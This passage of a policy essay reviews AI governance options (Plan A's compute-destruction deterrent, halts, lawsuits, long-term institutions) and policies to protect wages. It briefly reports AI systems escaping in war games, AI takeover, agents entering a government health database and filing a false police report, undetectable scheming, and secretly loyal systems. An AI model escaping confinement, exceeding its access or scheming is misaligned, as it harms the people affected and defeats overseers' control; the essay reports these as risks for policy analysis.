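Data centres keep growing under Plan A, so a race that restarted in 2035 would use far more computing power than one in 2029. Plan A therefore proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", which lets the United States and China destroy each other's new data centres. The chips could be designed to stop working unless they regularly receive a code from the rival country. The United States could also build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, so that each could seize the other's data centres without attacking the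 other's home territory.

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson explains why this may not be enough. Using the AI Futures Project's figures, he assumes that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, which is two tenfold increases, so the explosion would be about 25 times as fast. Two more tenfold increases by 2040 would make it about 625 times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and, if the rule holds that far, about 14 hours in 2040.

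The threat of destruction would have to work within that time, and Davidson doubts that governments would carry it out. Nuclear deterrence works because each side holds back for fear of retaliation. Here the same fear would discourage a country from punishing a cheat, since it would lose its own data centres too. China would have another reason to hesitate, because punishing American cheating would reduce its computing power from more than half of the United States' to about a tenth. In the 2040 scenario, China has 20% of the world's computing power and the United States has 35%. If both lost everything built under the deal, they would return to roughly their earlier shares of 8% and 80%.

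Kokotajlo replies that destroying data centres should be very damaging, so that governments do it only to prevent something worse. If they hold back, they probably think the danger is modest, and the world will still have had several extra years to study the problem. This argument works when everybody can see the danger, but it is less convincing when experts disagree about whether a new system is dangerous and governments have only days to decide.

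### The least secure assumptions

Destruction is the weakest part of the design, but the plan also depends on political assumptions. It assumes that the American government acts wisely, while its portrayal of China is meant to be realistic. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that individual authors give Plan A a 3–15% chance of happening, and that their analysis puts the chance of the deal collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. The deal would have to last about eleven years to reach 2040. Even if governments adopt Plan A, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

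The governments would also have to judge correctly which research is safe. The authors worry most about regulators approving an AI that turns out to be dangerous. In one of their examples, set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to learn on the job. This alarms American regulators but not Chinese ones, so the two presidents bargain and shout at each other until they agree on a ban. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that agreements normally include a procedure for settling disputes, and that neither country is likely to expose its economy to its main rival without one. Kokotajlo replied that he would welcome a better procedure, and that case-by-case bargaining would still be better than the present situation.

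Plan A describes an action in unusual detail, but it falls short of a working plan because it names no observable condition that would start that action. Its authors have at least rehearsed the deal it proposes. About ten of their roughly 100 war games began with the two countries already interested in such a deal, and those games went better on average. This is weak evidence for the plan, because those games skipped the hardest step, which is getting both countries interested. In the other games, players often agreed to shut AI down, but usually only after a dangerous system had escaped.

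### A halt, a national project or more competition

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt with no end date. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for many years. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and ban dangerous research until development could proceed safely. People could keep using today's AI.

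*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the plan as saying that people should prefer a halt if they think it would be stable and that more capable AI wouldn't help much with safety. According to the plan, even a well-run halt could collapse within about a decade, but Plan A itself has almost even odds of doing the same. The better argument for Plan A is that it would use the time to learn about safety. In roughly two of the war games, players restricted computing power without seeing what companies did with it. They learned little about safety, and then a new administration lifted the restrictions and AI took over.

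A government could instead bring the most advanced work into a single national project. It could then stop the work with one order, and no domestic competitor would carry on. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes the practical obstacles. Factories in Taiwan make most of the chips, Chinese parts in the data centres could contain hidden flaws, and the leading companies' security is far too weak to withstand hostile states. The option to stop also loses much of its value if a rival is close behind, so a national project would still need either a long lead or an agreement with China. *AI-enabled coups* warns of another danger of centralisation, that the leaders of an AI project could build systems secretly loyal to them.

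The remaining option is to let companies compete and rely on their own safeguards. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok defends this approach in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. He asks what anyone could have learned from a pause in 2023 about making the much stronger models of 2026 safe. He expects safety to keep improving along with ability because customers want AI that does what they ask. He has a point, but customers can only reward safety they can observe, and they can't detect the scheming that worries Kokotajlo.

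### The attempt to stop development in court

On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofits asked a California court to stop AI companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). No government had done this. The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business as defendants.

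The plaintiffs rely on a state law against unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they call five practices unlawful, including developing superintelligence and self-improving AI. They cite OpenAI's July accident and later cases in which AI agents entered an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. As of 13 November, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

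A court order could slow the leading American companies without waiting for a treaty. But it would bind only the companies being sued, and it wouldn't help the United States see what Chinese data centres were doing. If rivals didn't slow down, Congress would come under pressure to override the order.

### What delay would cost

If delaying AI postpones a cure for one cancer from 2031 to 2036, people whom the cure could have saved will die in those five years. Delay would also postpone economic growth that would have lifted people out of poverty. Alexander, who supports Plan A, concedes that blocking technology has historically been one of the worst bets a society can make. He adds that AI might reduce other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, so at some point further delay would do more harm than good.

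His reply is that Plan A gives up very little of this. It allows AI as good as top human experts by the mid-2030s, and he expects cures for cancer by 2035. Plan A forecasts that the economy will double every year at its fastest. Mowshowitz, who is sympathetic, considers the growth forecasts too optimistic, but the reply would hold with only a fraction of that growth. A full halt would give up more. Kokotajlo thinks that today's AI, if frozen, would still change the world as much as the internet did over 20 years, but a halt would rule out discoveries that need better models.

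All of this assumes that superintelligence is close. If it isn't, delay has drawbacks and prevents nothing. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is unsure whether it is close and suggests agreeing now on triggers, such as unemployment above 25%. If enough of them occurred, the sceptics would become more open to a slowdown. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone would honour such a bargain, since people have ignored supposed red lines before. Writing the triggers into law would make them harder to ignore, but unemployment is a poor trigger because AI could become dangerous inside a company before many people lose their jobs.

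### Rivals who refuse

China may not want a deal. The critique of Plan A's missing procedures puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months and points out that China leads in batteries, electricity and industrial robots. A rising power that doesn't expect to lose might not accept some of the most invasive inspections in history. Other critics predict that China would accept equality but reject a treaty that preserves American superiority, and that American politicians would demand such a treaty. Davidson worries instead that Plan A would help China so much that it could win if the deal collapsed.

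Kokotajlo admits that Chinese leaders probably don't worry much about losing control of AI and may believe that time is on their side. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same. Companies use perhaps half of their computing power for research and training, and a rule could limit that to 20%. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25–50%. Chinese companies copy American methods, so he expects them to slow down too. That is plausible while they are behind, but an American rule alone would not slow them down if they caught up.

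### Power for the enforcers

The technology writer Ramez Naam calls Plan A "a recipe for authoritarianism" despite its good intentions, because governments would control who may use large amounts of computing power. Surveillance is a more specific danger. If people run businesses and election campaigns with AI's help, anyone who can read what passes through the data centres can read almost everything. According to the critique of the missing procedures, Plan A fully guarantees deletion of users' data on at most 100,000 chips' worth of computing power, while up to 100 billion chips' worth would lack that guarantee.

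Kokotajlo answers that the plan would still work with far more private use. He also argues that a race is worse for freedom, since it could leave one company or president in control of the only superintelligence. Plan A, he says, would let many companies in many countries catch up and let the public see what values developers put into their AI. The comparison is fair, but privacy is the easiest part of the plan for a government to drop, because no rival power would enforce the privacy rules as it would the inspections. Enforcement would be left to the governments that would gain from breaking them.

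### Critics who want more restraint

Some critics object that research could continue secretly, or even openly. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that scientists might discover a method so efficient that superintelligence runs on modest hardware. Inspecting giant data centres would then be useless, and Plan A's rule that companies publish their research would spread the method worldwide. He wants secrecy laws like those that once covered radar, and ideally a ban on new models. Another reader replies that the American and Chinese governments would still know the method under such laws, and that either could use it without telling the other. Kokotajlo objects that restricting scientists' speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

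Nate Soares of MIRI expects people and AIs working together on safety to settle on wrong answers and then push ahead. He prefers a full halt but thinks attempting Plan A might produce evidence that persuades leaders to halt fully.

Davidson instead leans towards freezing the construction of data centres and chip factories and letting software improve slowly, so that a breakdown would be less explosive. Governments could later allow more chips if software proved hard to make safe, but would be very reluctant to demolish existing data centres. Kokotajlo calls this "a very reasonable alternative", though he points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm and that software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do.

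Verification, at least, has support within the industry. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that on 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends using existing talks with China to prepare verification and agree on guidelines for rapid progress. A government can prepare verification now, even if it hasn't decided whether to slow AI down. Without that preparation, an agreement reached in a crisis would begin with data centres switched off for months.

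## What would a plan for arrival in 20 to 100 years, or later, contain?

Human-level AI could be decades away, either because governments delay it or because the research proves harder than it now looks. Ord's distribution, interpolated as before, gives about a 30% chance of arrival between 2046 and 2126 and a 10% chance of arrival later or never. Most of today's ministers and company heads will have retired or died by then, so a plan for those cases can't assign tasks to them. It has to rely on work that builds up over decades and on institutions that people will keep renewing.

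### How different the world would be

In his essay for Forethought, Ord compares arrival in 2028 with arrival in 2035. In 2028 the American president, the leading companies and the main techniques would probably be the same as today. By 2035 a financial crash might have wiped out the companies that took an early lead. China might have a strong chip industry, because American export controls gave it a good reason to build one and it would have had 13 years to do so. Unemployment might be in double digits, and voters might accept rules that no legislature would pass now.

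That gap is only seven years, and the world would be even stranger by 2060. Ord therefore advises people who plan for late arrival to be wary of measures tailored to today's world and more open to ideas that couldn't work yet. He also suggests spending less time on the daily AI news.

In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2014) reviewed proposals for dealing with AGI, which many researchers then expected within "twenty to one hundred years". They sorted the proposals into actions society could take, external limits on what an AI can do, and designs that make an AI safe from within. For the medium term they favoured regulation, merging people with machines, confining AI, building "oracles" that only answer questions, and giving AI motives that make it easier to control. For the long term they preferred AI that learns human values and AI with a human-like design.

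Twelve years later, regulation and confinement are still central, and OpenAI's accident in July 2026 was a failure of confinement. The survey's advice about design has held up less well. Companies now sell agents that take actions as well as answer questions, and the leading systems were developed from text prediction instead of by copying the human mind. One survey is limited evidence, but it suggests that planners should specify what a safeguard has to achieve and leave the method open.

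Sotala and Yampolskiy also describe a danger relevant to a slow arrival. As AI does more of the work, people leave more decisions to it, and the systems become harder to replace even if they stop obeying. No single event would set off an emergency plan. A hospital or tax office could guard against this by proving every few years that it can change its AI supplier or run for a week without AI.

### Work that pays off slowly

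Some work produces most of its value years after it begins. Ord's examples include founding a research field, an organisation or a movement, writing a book, doing foundational research, taking a PhD, changing career, rising through a government, and training students. In 2009 he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate much of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. About ten years ago, Allan Dafoe told Ord he was trying to start a field called "AI governance", and Ord didn't know what he meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete to hire them.

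The obvious objection is that AI may arrive before such work pays off. Ord nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risks, for that reason, and afterwards he thought it was too late to write another. He then worked out how much the risk of being late should count:

1. A book needs about five years to have an effect, including time to plan it, sell it to a publisher, write it and wait for people to read it.
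2. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5. Assume that the book is worthless in that case.
3. The chance that the book is in time is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If the book would otherwise be worth *V*, its expected value is 0.8 × *V*.

The risk therefore reduces the project's value by a fifth, which is much less than he had assumed. The same method works for slower projects. The second row below uses Ord's median of 2038, and the third uses the interpolated 60% chance of arrival by 2046.

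| Years before the work pays off | Chance that AI comes first | Expected value kept |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 80% |
| 12 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | about 60% | about 40% |

A 20-year project must be expected to do about two and a half times as much good as one that helps immediately. That is hard to achieve with a book but easy with a research field, where each student may train several more.

The calculation is slightly generous, because a book that comes out a year before transformative AI has only a year to do any good. It also depends heavily on the forecast. Greenblatt gives a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated within five years, and anyone who treats that as the deadline would count only half the book's value. Ord adds that safety work done now may be worth more because few people are doing it, which can matter more than the risk of being late. Overall, he guesses that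 a person whose best option takes five to ten years to pay off should stick with it about half the time.

### Measures for 2046 to 2126

**Research fields** come first because other measures need people trained in them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that AI researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas. For decades they sidelined neural networks, the technique behind every leading model today. Safety researchers could make the same mistake by studying only language models. A few permanent university posts for people working on other designs would reduce that risk at little cost.

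**Professional standards** place duties on people, so they can outlast any particular technique. Wyoming began licensing engineers in 1907, and the other American states took about forty years to follow. A similar system for people who build or supervise powerful AI would need an exam, a duty to refuse unsafe work, and a body that can revoke members' licenses. If licensing began in 2030 and spread at the same pace, it would be fully in place in about 2070.

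**Education** has an even longer horizon. A child who started school at five in 2026 will be 25 in 2046 and 65 in 2086. Nobody knows which jobs will exist then, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and checking that it did. Both tasks require knowledge of the subject. Narayanan (2026) warns in *What will be left for us to work on?* that people who expect AI to replace them soon may stop building skills. If AI instead makes skilled people more productive, they will have missed their best years for learning.

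**Legal status for AI agents** can develop in steps, as it did for companies. Britain introduced simple company registration in 1844 and general limited liability in 1855, and in 1896 its highest court confirmed that a company is legally separate from its owner. The law could start by requiring each AI agent to have a registered owner and insurance. An agent sold in 2030 might still be managing buildings in 2060, long after its maker went bankrupt, and anyone it harmed would need somebody to sue. Deciding whether an AI should own property or go to court in its own name can wait, since such rights would be hard to take back.

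**Treaty bodies** take longest. In *Wisdom at the Brink* (2018), a draft book on nuclear weapons, nanotechnology, synthetic biology and AI, the historian Michael Bess describes two routes to the end of the century. On the "smart path", countries first cooperate more closely on regulation, then gradually share more of their governance and replace national defence with collective security. On the "muddling path", they make do with improvised fixes and learn from disasters. In the book's fictional episodes, safeguards prevent an accidental catastrophe in 2047, countries abolish nuclear weapons in 2094, and collective security stops a rogue government from building superintelligence in 2109.

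Bess argues that a fast takeoff becomes much more likely if countries go on competing as they do now. His path has no trigger that would move countries from one stage to the next, and its last stages require a transformation of world politics. The early stages are more realistic, and they have a precedent in the International Atomic Energy Agency, which also developed in stages, each useful before the next one existed. The agency opened in 1957, began checking compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty after 1970, and gained wider inspection powers from a 1997 protocol, which followed the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme.

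AI may have reached the first stage. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence to record what scientists agree and disagree about, and the panel published its *Preliminary Report* in 2026. The panel doesn't recommend policies. Governments could next have an international body collect accident reports, and later give it the right to inspect.

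### A review every five years until 2114

Plans that run for decades need someone to notice when they go out of date. The longest-running attempt to do this is the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). It grew out of a 2008–09 panel on the long-term future of AI that raised questions too big for a single study. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz proposed a century-long programme, and Stanford University accepted it in 2014. Every five years, a standing committee recruits a new panel of experts to answer the same set of questions.

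The first AI100 report appeared in 2016. According to Stanford HAI's *The latest chapter in a 100-year study says AI's promises and perils*, the second, in 2021, concluded that the field had reached a turning point and needed to pay attention to everyday uses and abuses of AI. The third came out on 10 November 2026. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists its 12 main findings, including that few people predicted the progress of the past five years, that the public has had little say in it, and that governments have reached little agreement on how to govern AI.

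Repeating the questions shows what each panel missed, which a new commission with new questions can't do. But five years is a long time between reports. ChatGPT appeared between the second and third, and the latest panel warns, "This report will be out of date by the time you read it" (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, an annual survey conceived within the study, partly fills the gap. The UN panel plans shorter briefs during the year.

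AI100 also has no power to make anyone act, but a legislature could provide that power. Under Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, an independent committee reports to Parliament every year and the government has to reply. An AI law could copy this arrangement and also let the committee call an early review when something unexpected happens.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" offers the best argument for planning on decades of gradual change. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean trivial. They separate inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to use the products. Society feels the effects mainly at the last stage, which is slow.

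Electricity is their main example. Nearly 40 years passed after Edison's first power station before the gains showed up in productivity figures, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. Caution slows adoption further where mistakes can cause serious harm. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that did well in its own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

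They also argue that AI able to do all valuable work would never arrive, however good AI became, because when a machine takes over a task, the task becomes cheap and people turn to work that machines can't yet do. But *Is "AI as normal technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Narayanan himself foresees company heads being able to hand most of their big decisions to AI. Many people would call such AI human-level. Part of the dispute about "never" is therefore about what "human-level" means, and the rest is about whether institutions will have time to adapt.

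They also argue that badly behaved systems should fail early, because a system has to perform well on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. They add that companies can control AI by auditing it, monitoring it, limiting its access and building in automatic cut-offs, as engineers do with other machines.

### How the argument has held up

The evidence on adoption is mixed. The Decoder (2026) reports that generative AI reached 53% of the population faster than personal computers or the internet did. But Narayanan and Kapoor had warned against measuring adoption by the number of users instead of hours of use. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, yet it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. According to Constantin, the latest AI100 panel found no effect in national economic data or company returns and concluded that "AI is not yet paying its way".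 So far the economy as a whole looks much as Narayanan and Kapoor said it would, although the panel thinks AI is already transforming software and mathematics.

Their view of AI's capability has shifted somewhat. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly. They announced a new research organisation, STABL, which will study, among other things, whether AI can automate AI research. In their first test, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote on open-ended research questions. This result is compatible with METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, since an AI assistant can speed up a researcher without being able to write a good paper alone. Narayanan now says that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a sudden break with the past, such as AI that improves itself.

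The claim that risks come mainly from using AI rather than developing it has held up worst. OpenAI's July accident happened inside the company, before any customer had adopted the agents. Slow adoption gives workers and regulators time, but it doesn't protect against that kind of accident. The argument is therefore a good guide to how fast the economy will change, but it is a poor reason to drop the emergency measures for early arrival.

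### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor's main recommendation is resilience, meaning the capacity to absorb harms of any origin and keep essential functions going. It involves acting before a harm occurs in order to limit the damage afterwards. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that normal technologies can have unforeseeable effects, so institutions need to react well to surprises. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay groups the measures as follows:

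- protecting the foundations of society, such as a free press and fair labour markets;
- building the means to act, through research funding, openness from developers, and technical expertise in government;
- measures that help whatever happens, such as early warning systems, accident reports and protection for whistleblowers;
- spreading AI widely, through competition, openly released models and several regulators instead of one.

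Even some people who reject the premise support the first three groups. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that the policy conclusions may be right precisely because AI is not normal, and stresses the need to strengthen defences as attackers improve.

The fourth group is a gamble, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that it could make a superintelligence harder to control. They prefer it to restricting who can have powerful AI, because the knowledge is already widespread, training keeps getting cheaper, and concentrating AI in a few hands creates single points of failure. They advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. A government can abolish an extra regulator, but nobody can recall an openly released model once thousands of people have copied it, so a planner who gives any weight to early arrival should treat such releases separately from the rest of the group.

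They would also object to the calculation about Ord's book. They think probabilities for AI risk have no sound basis, because there is neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model. They favour policies that remain useful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. The table applies that test to the case in which human-level AI never arrives, and its ratings are judgements.

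| Measure | Value if human-level AI never comes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accident reports and whistleblower protection | High | Today's AI already causes accidents |
| Backups for essential services | High | They also help with cyber attacks and storms |
| Broad education and AI expertise in government | High | Ordinary AI still needs supervision |
| Professional standards and registered owners for agents | Medium | They help with fraud and negligence but add paperwork |
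| Power to halt a dangerous system | Low to medium | Rarely needed, and open to abuse |
| Research on controlling superintelligence | Low | Some methods would carry over to weaker systems |
| Worldwide inspection of AI chips | Very low | Expensive and intrusive, with little left to prevent |
| Full legal rights for AI agents | Possibly negative | Owners could use them to avoid liability |

The money in the lower rows would insure against a disaster that never came, so it makes sense to spend it in small amounts and renew the funding at each review. The items in the upper rows are justified without any forecast.

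### When the predicted date passes

Ord observes that most people treat a named year as the date after which they can complain that nothing has happened. He expects this to happen to the scenario *AI 2027*, which was meant as an illustration but which many newspapers reported as a prediction. Even if Ord's distribution is right, a minister who predicted transformative AI by 2038 would have a 50% chance of being wrong and looking foolish.

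Inaccurate forecast dates can also do direct harm. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within about five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites an August 2026 article that found AI had changed radiologists' work but not replaced them. Hospitals that had stopped training radiologists would now be short of them.

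Planners can protect themselves by publishing a range of dates and a clear threshold, and by letting outsiders check their forecasts against what happens. They can also decide in advance what they will do if AI hasn't reached the threshold by a given date. In 2027, for example, a government could announce that it sees a 20% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2031. It could add that if AI still can't do most office work without correction by then, half of the emergency team will move to slower projects at the start of 2032, and the government will publish a new range.

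## How could work and income be protected?

Most households live on wages, and governments get much of their revenue from taxes and social insurance contributions on earnings. If AI pushes wages down, more people will need help just as those taxes and contributions bring in less.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026) describe how the usual tax base erodes as AI reduces labour's share of income. Suppose a country has $100 billion of income: $60 billion in wages, taxed at 30%, and $40 billion in profits and other capital income, taxed at 15%. The government collects $18 billion plus $6 billion, or $24 billion. If wages halve and capital income makes up the difference, it collects $9 billion plus $10.5 billion, or $19.5 billion. The economy would have to grow by 23% to bring revenue back to $24 billion.

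### What AI does to a wage

Employers won't keep paying a worker more than the work brings in. In an invented example, a bookkeeper prepares ten sets of accounts a month, which sell for $500 each.

| Situation | Sets a month | Price per set | Cost of AI | Left to pay the bookkeeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | $500 | None | $5,000 |
| AI helps, and clients order far more | 20 | $350 | $500 | $6,500 |
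| AI takes over half the tasks, and clients order little more | 20 | $200 | $500 | $3,500 |
| AI does the whole job for $40 | 10 | $40 | None | $400 |

The AI could be identical in the second and third rows. The rows differ in how many more accounts clients want once the price falls, which tests of the AI's abilities can't measure. In the last row, a person can't earn more than the AI would cost for the same work, so the most they can earn drops whenever AI gets cheaper. The bookkeeper's best option is then to change occupation, which works as long as there are enough other jobs that AI can't do.

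*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), by the economist Anton Korinek, describes two opposing effects on wages. Automation leaves workers competing for fewer tasks, which lowers wages. Meanwhile, businesses accumulate capital, such as machines and buildings, which raises demand for the tasks that still need people. If automation happens too fast for capital accumulation to offset its effect, wages can fall even if some tasks are never automated.

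Korinek and Suh, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), simulated four versions of the race:

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Slow | Rise roughly in step with the returns to capital, while output grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Complete in 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Complete in 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
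| Bout of automation | A large share of tasks at once, then slower | Collapse, then recover as capital accumulates |

In the baseline AGI scenario, wages rise before they collapse, so several years of wage growth wouldn't show that workers were safe. The last scenario is more encouraging because people need support only until capital catches up, but during the collapse nobody could be sure which scenario they were in.

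These are simulations of a simplified economy. Korinek, who is affiliated with Anthropic's research institute, also describes a better outcome in slides for the Bank of England. In it, machine-made goods keep getting cheaper, while work that depends on a "human touch" stays scarce. Nurses and musicians might then be well paid, as long as their customers still had an income.

Wages may also change at a different time from AI's test scores. In *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) distinguish an AI's competence at individual skills from the ability of many AI agents to coordinate. An agent that codes well can take over some of a programmer's tasks, but agents that can divide up work and check one another could take over much of what a firm does. Imas expects the effect to appear in wages before employment, so a policy that waits for unemployment to rise might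 start only after wages have been affected.

### Which policies would last?

Governments have to choose policies before they know which scenario they are in. *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) evaluates eleven policies against four criteria: welfare and resilience, agency and democratic empowerment, feasibility, and durability across scenarios. Shares can give people more agency than a monthly payment worth the same as the dividends, because a new government can cancel the payment more easily than it can confiscate the shares. Durability matters because a retraining scheme that works well when one occupation shrinks is nearly useless when most occupations do.

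A research paper from Google DeepMind, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, assessed 24 measures in conditions ranging from mild economic shocks to almost no human labour. It recommends a phased "least regret" strategy, centred on a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy. An automated system of several agents carried out the assessment, so the result is closer to structured opinion than to evidence from trials.

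A negative income tax guarantees a minimum income and withdraws it gradually as people earn more. Suppose the guarantee is $12,000 a year and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned:

- Someone who earns nothing receives $12,000.
- Someone who earns $10,000 receives $7,000, for a total of $17,000.
- Someone who earns $24,000 or more receives nothing.

If AI has little effect on most wages, few people qualify and the scheme stays fairly cheap. If wages collapse, payments rise without a new law, until almost everyone receives the full amount. This is a good reason to expect the scheme to last across scenarios. A government would have to pay it monthly, though, because people who lose their wages in March can't wait for next year's tax return.

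The table applies the four criteria to seven common proposals, splitting durability into two cases. The ratings are rough judgements, not DeepMind's.

| Policy | What it provides | Welfare | Agency | Feasible by 2031 | Value if most jobs remain | Value if few jobs remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer unemployment insurance | Part of a lost wage for a limited time | High | Medium | High | High | Low |
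| Wage insurance | A top-up for people who move to worse-paid jobs | Medium | High | High | High | Very low |
| Retraining | Skills for another occupation | Medium | High | High | Medium | Very low |
| Negative income tax | A guarantee that shrinks as earnings rise | High | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Universal basic income | The same payment for everyone | High | Medium | Low | Low | High |
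| Shared ownership | Shares, or dividends from a public fund | Low at first | High | Low | Medium | High |
| Tax on automation | Fewer layoffs, and some revenue | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

Jacobs and Imas both work for Google DeepMind. An AI developer has an interest in remedies funded by general taxation rather than by a tax on its own product, so their approach is worth comparing with proposals from elsewhere.

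Another developer, Anthropic, ties its recommendations in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to three levels of American unemployment. At about 5%, it would support training, wage insurance and wider access to personal investment accounts. At about 10%, it would prioritize larger unemployment benefits, with help for particular sectors. If unemployment reaches unprecedented levels, Anthropic suggests that basic income, public wealth funds, shared equity and new taxes might be needed, but it is less certain about the right answers.

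*Solidarity Insurance*, from PERI, a research institute at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, proposes extra benefits for workers displaced by AI, funded by a tax on AI platforms. Unemployment insurance would replace 60% of prior wages for at least six months and cover more independent contractors. Worker organisations could run the insurance funds, as they do in several European countries. The *AI Disruption Plan*, from the centrist think tank Third Way, proposes a national minimum benefit that expands automatically when layoffs spike.

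All three would strengthen unemployment insurance, which suggests the policy is sensible, since their interests differ so much. They disagree about who should pay. PERI would tax AI platforms to fund its displacement benefits, while Anthropic raises the need for new revenue mainly in its most extreme scenario. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, economists outside the AI industry, also favour fiscal policies that work across different AI scenarios.

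### A benefit that extends itself

In July 2025, Senators Michael Bennet and Ron Wyden reintroduced a bill that would automatically extend unemployment benefits when unemployment rises (Office of Senator Michael Bennet, 2025). The bill has an indicator, a threshold and a planned response, which most AI proposals lack, though it wasn't written for AI.

Under the Office of Senator Michael Bennet's section-by-section summary, unemployed people in a state could claim 13 extra weeks of benefits if any of three conditions held:

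1. The state or national unemployment rate, averaged over three months, is at least 5.5%.
2. The national three-month average is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest level in the previous 12 months.
3. The insured unemployment rate, which counts people claiming benefits as a share of the jobs the insurance covers, is at least 5%.

The federal government would pay the full cost of the extra weeks instead of half, so states wouldn't have to pay a share while their revenue was falling.

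We can estimate the cost roughly by assuming that the labour force is 170 million, the average benefit is $450 a week, and 30% of unemployed people receive benefits. We also assume that half of those recipients use up their ordinary weeks. Thirteen extra weeks would cost $5,850 per person.

| Unemployment rate | Unemployed people | People using the extra weeks | Cost of one 13-week extension |
|---|---|---|---|
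| 4.5% | 7.65 million | 1.15 million | $6.7 billion |
| 10% | 17 million | 2.55 million | $14.9 billion |

The extension is cheap partly because it misses so many people. According to CBPP's *Unemployment Insurance System Unprepared for Another Recession*, the share of unemployed Americans receiving benefits fell from about 50% to under 30% over the 60 years before the pandemic, as the system left out self-employed people and many part-time workers. The Office of Senator Michael Bennet (2024) cites official figures showing that only about one in four eligible workers applies, and that three in five of those who don't apply think they don't qualify.

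The bill would therefore also create a permanent allowance of $250 a week for jobseekers with little or no insurance, as NELP's *The Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act Will Help Workers* explains. At 10% unemployment, about 11.9 million people would have no ordinary benefits. Paying them all this allowance for 13 weeks would cost $38.7 billion, more than twice as much as the extension, even though each person would receive much less.

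### How the trigger could misfire

The bill's second condition works well in a sudden recession but badly if AI removes jobs permanently. Suppose unemployment rises from 4% to 5% and stays there. The extra weeks begin when the average passes 4.5%. About a year later, the lowest rate in the previous 12 months is 5%, so the condition no longer holds and the extra weeks stop. Unemployment is still a point higher than before, but too low to meet the first condition.

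A slow rise in unemployment might never meet the second condition. If the rate climbs by 0.4 points a year from 4%, it takes nearly four years to reach 5.5%. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist known for doubting large productivity gains from AI, told Guggenheim (*AI's Economic Reckoning*, 2026) that 10% job displacement within a decade is likely. Spread evenly, that is one job in a hundred each year, and many of those workers would find other jobs, so the unemployment rate might move very little.

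The unemployment rate also leaves out people who stop looking for work. With 170 million people in the labour force and 4% unemployment, a million layoffs would raise the rate to 4.6% if they all kept looking, which is enough to start the extra weeks. If half of them gave up, the rate would reach only 4.3%. If Imas is right that wages move first, millions of people could take pay cuts before the rate rose.

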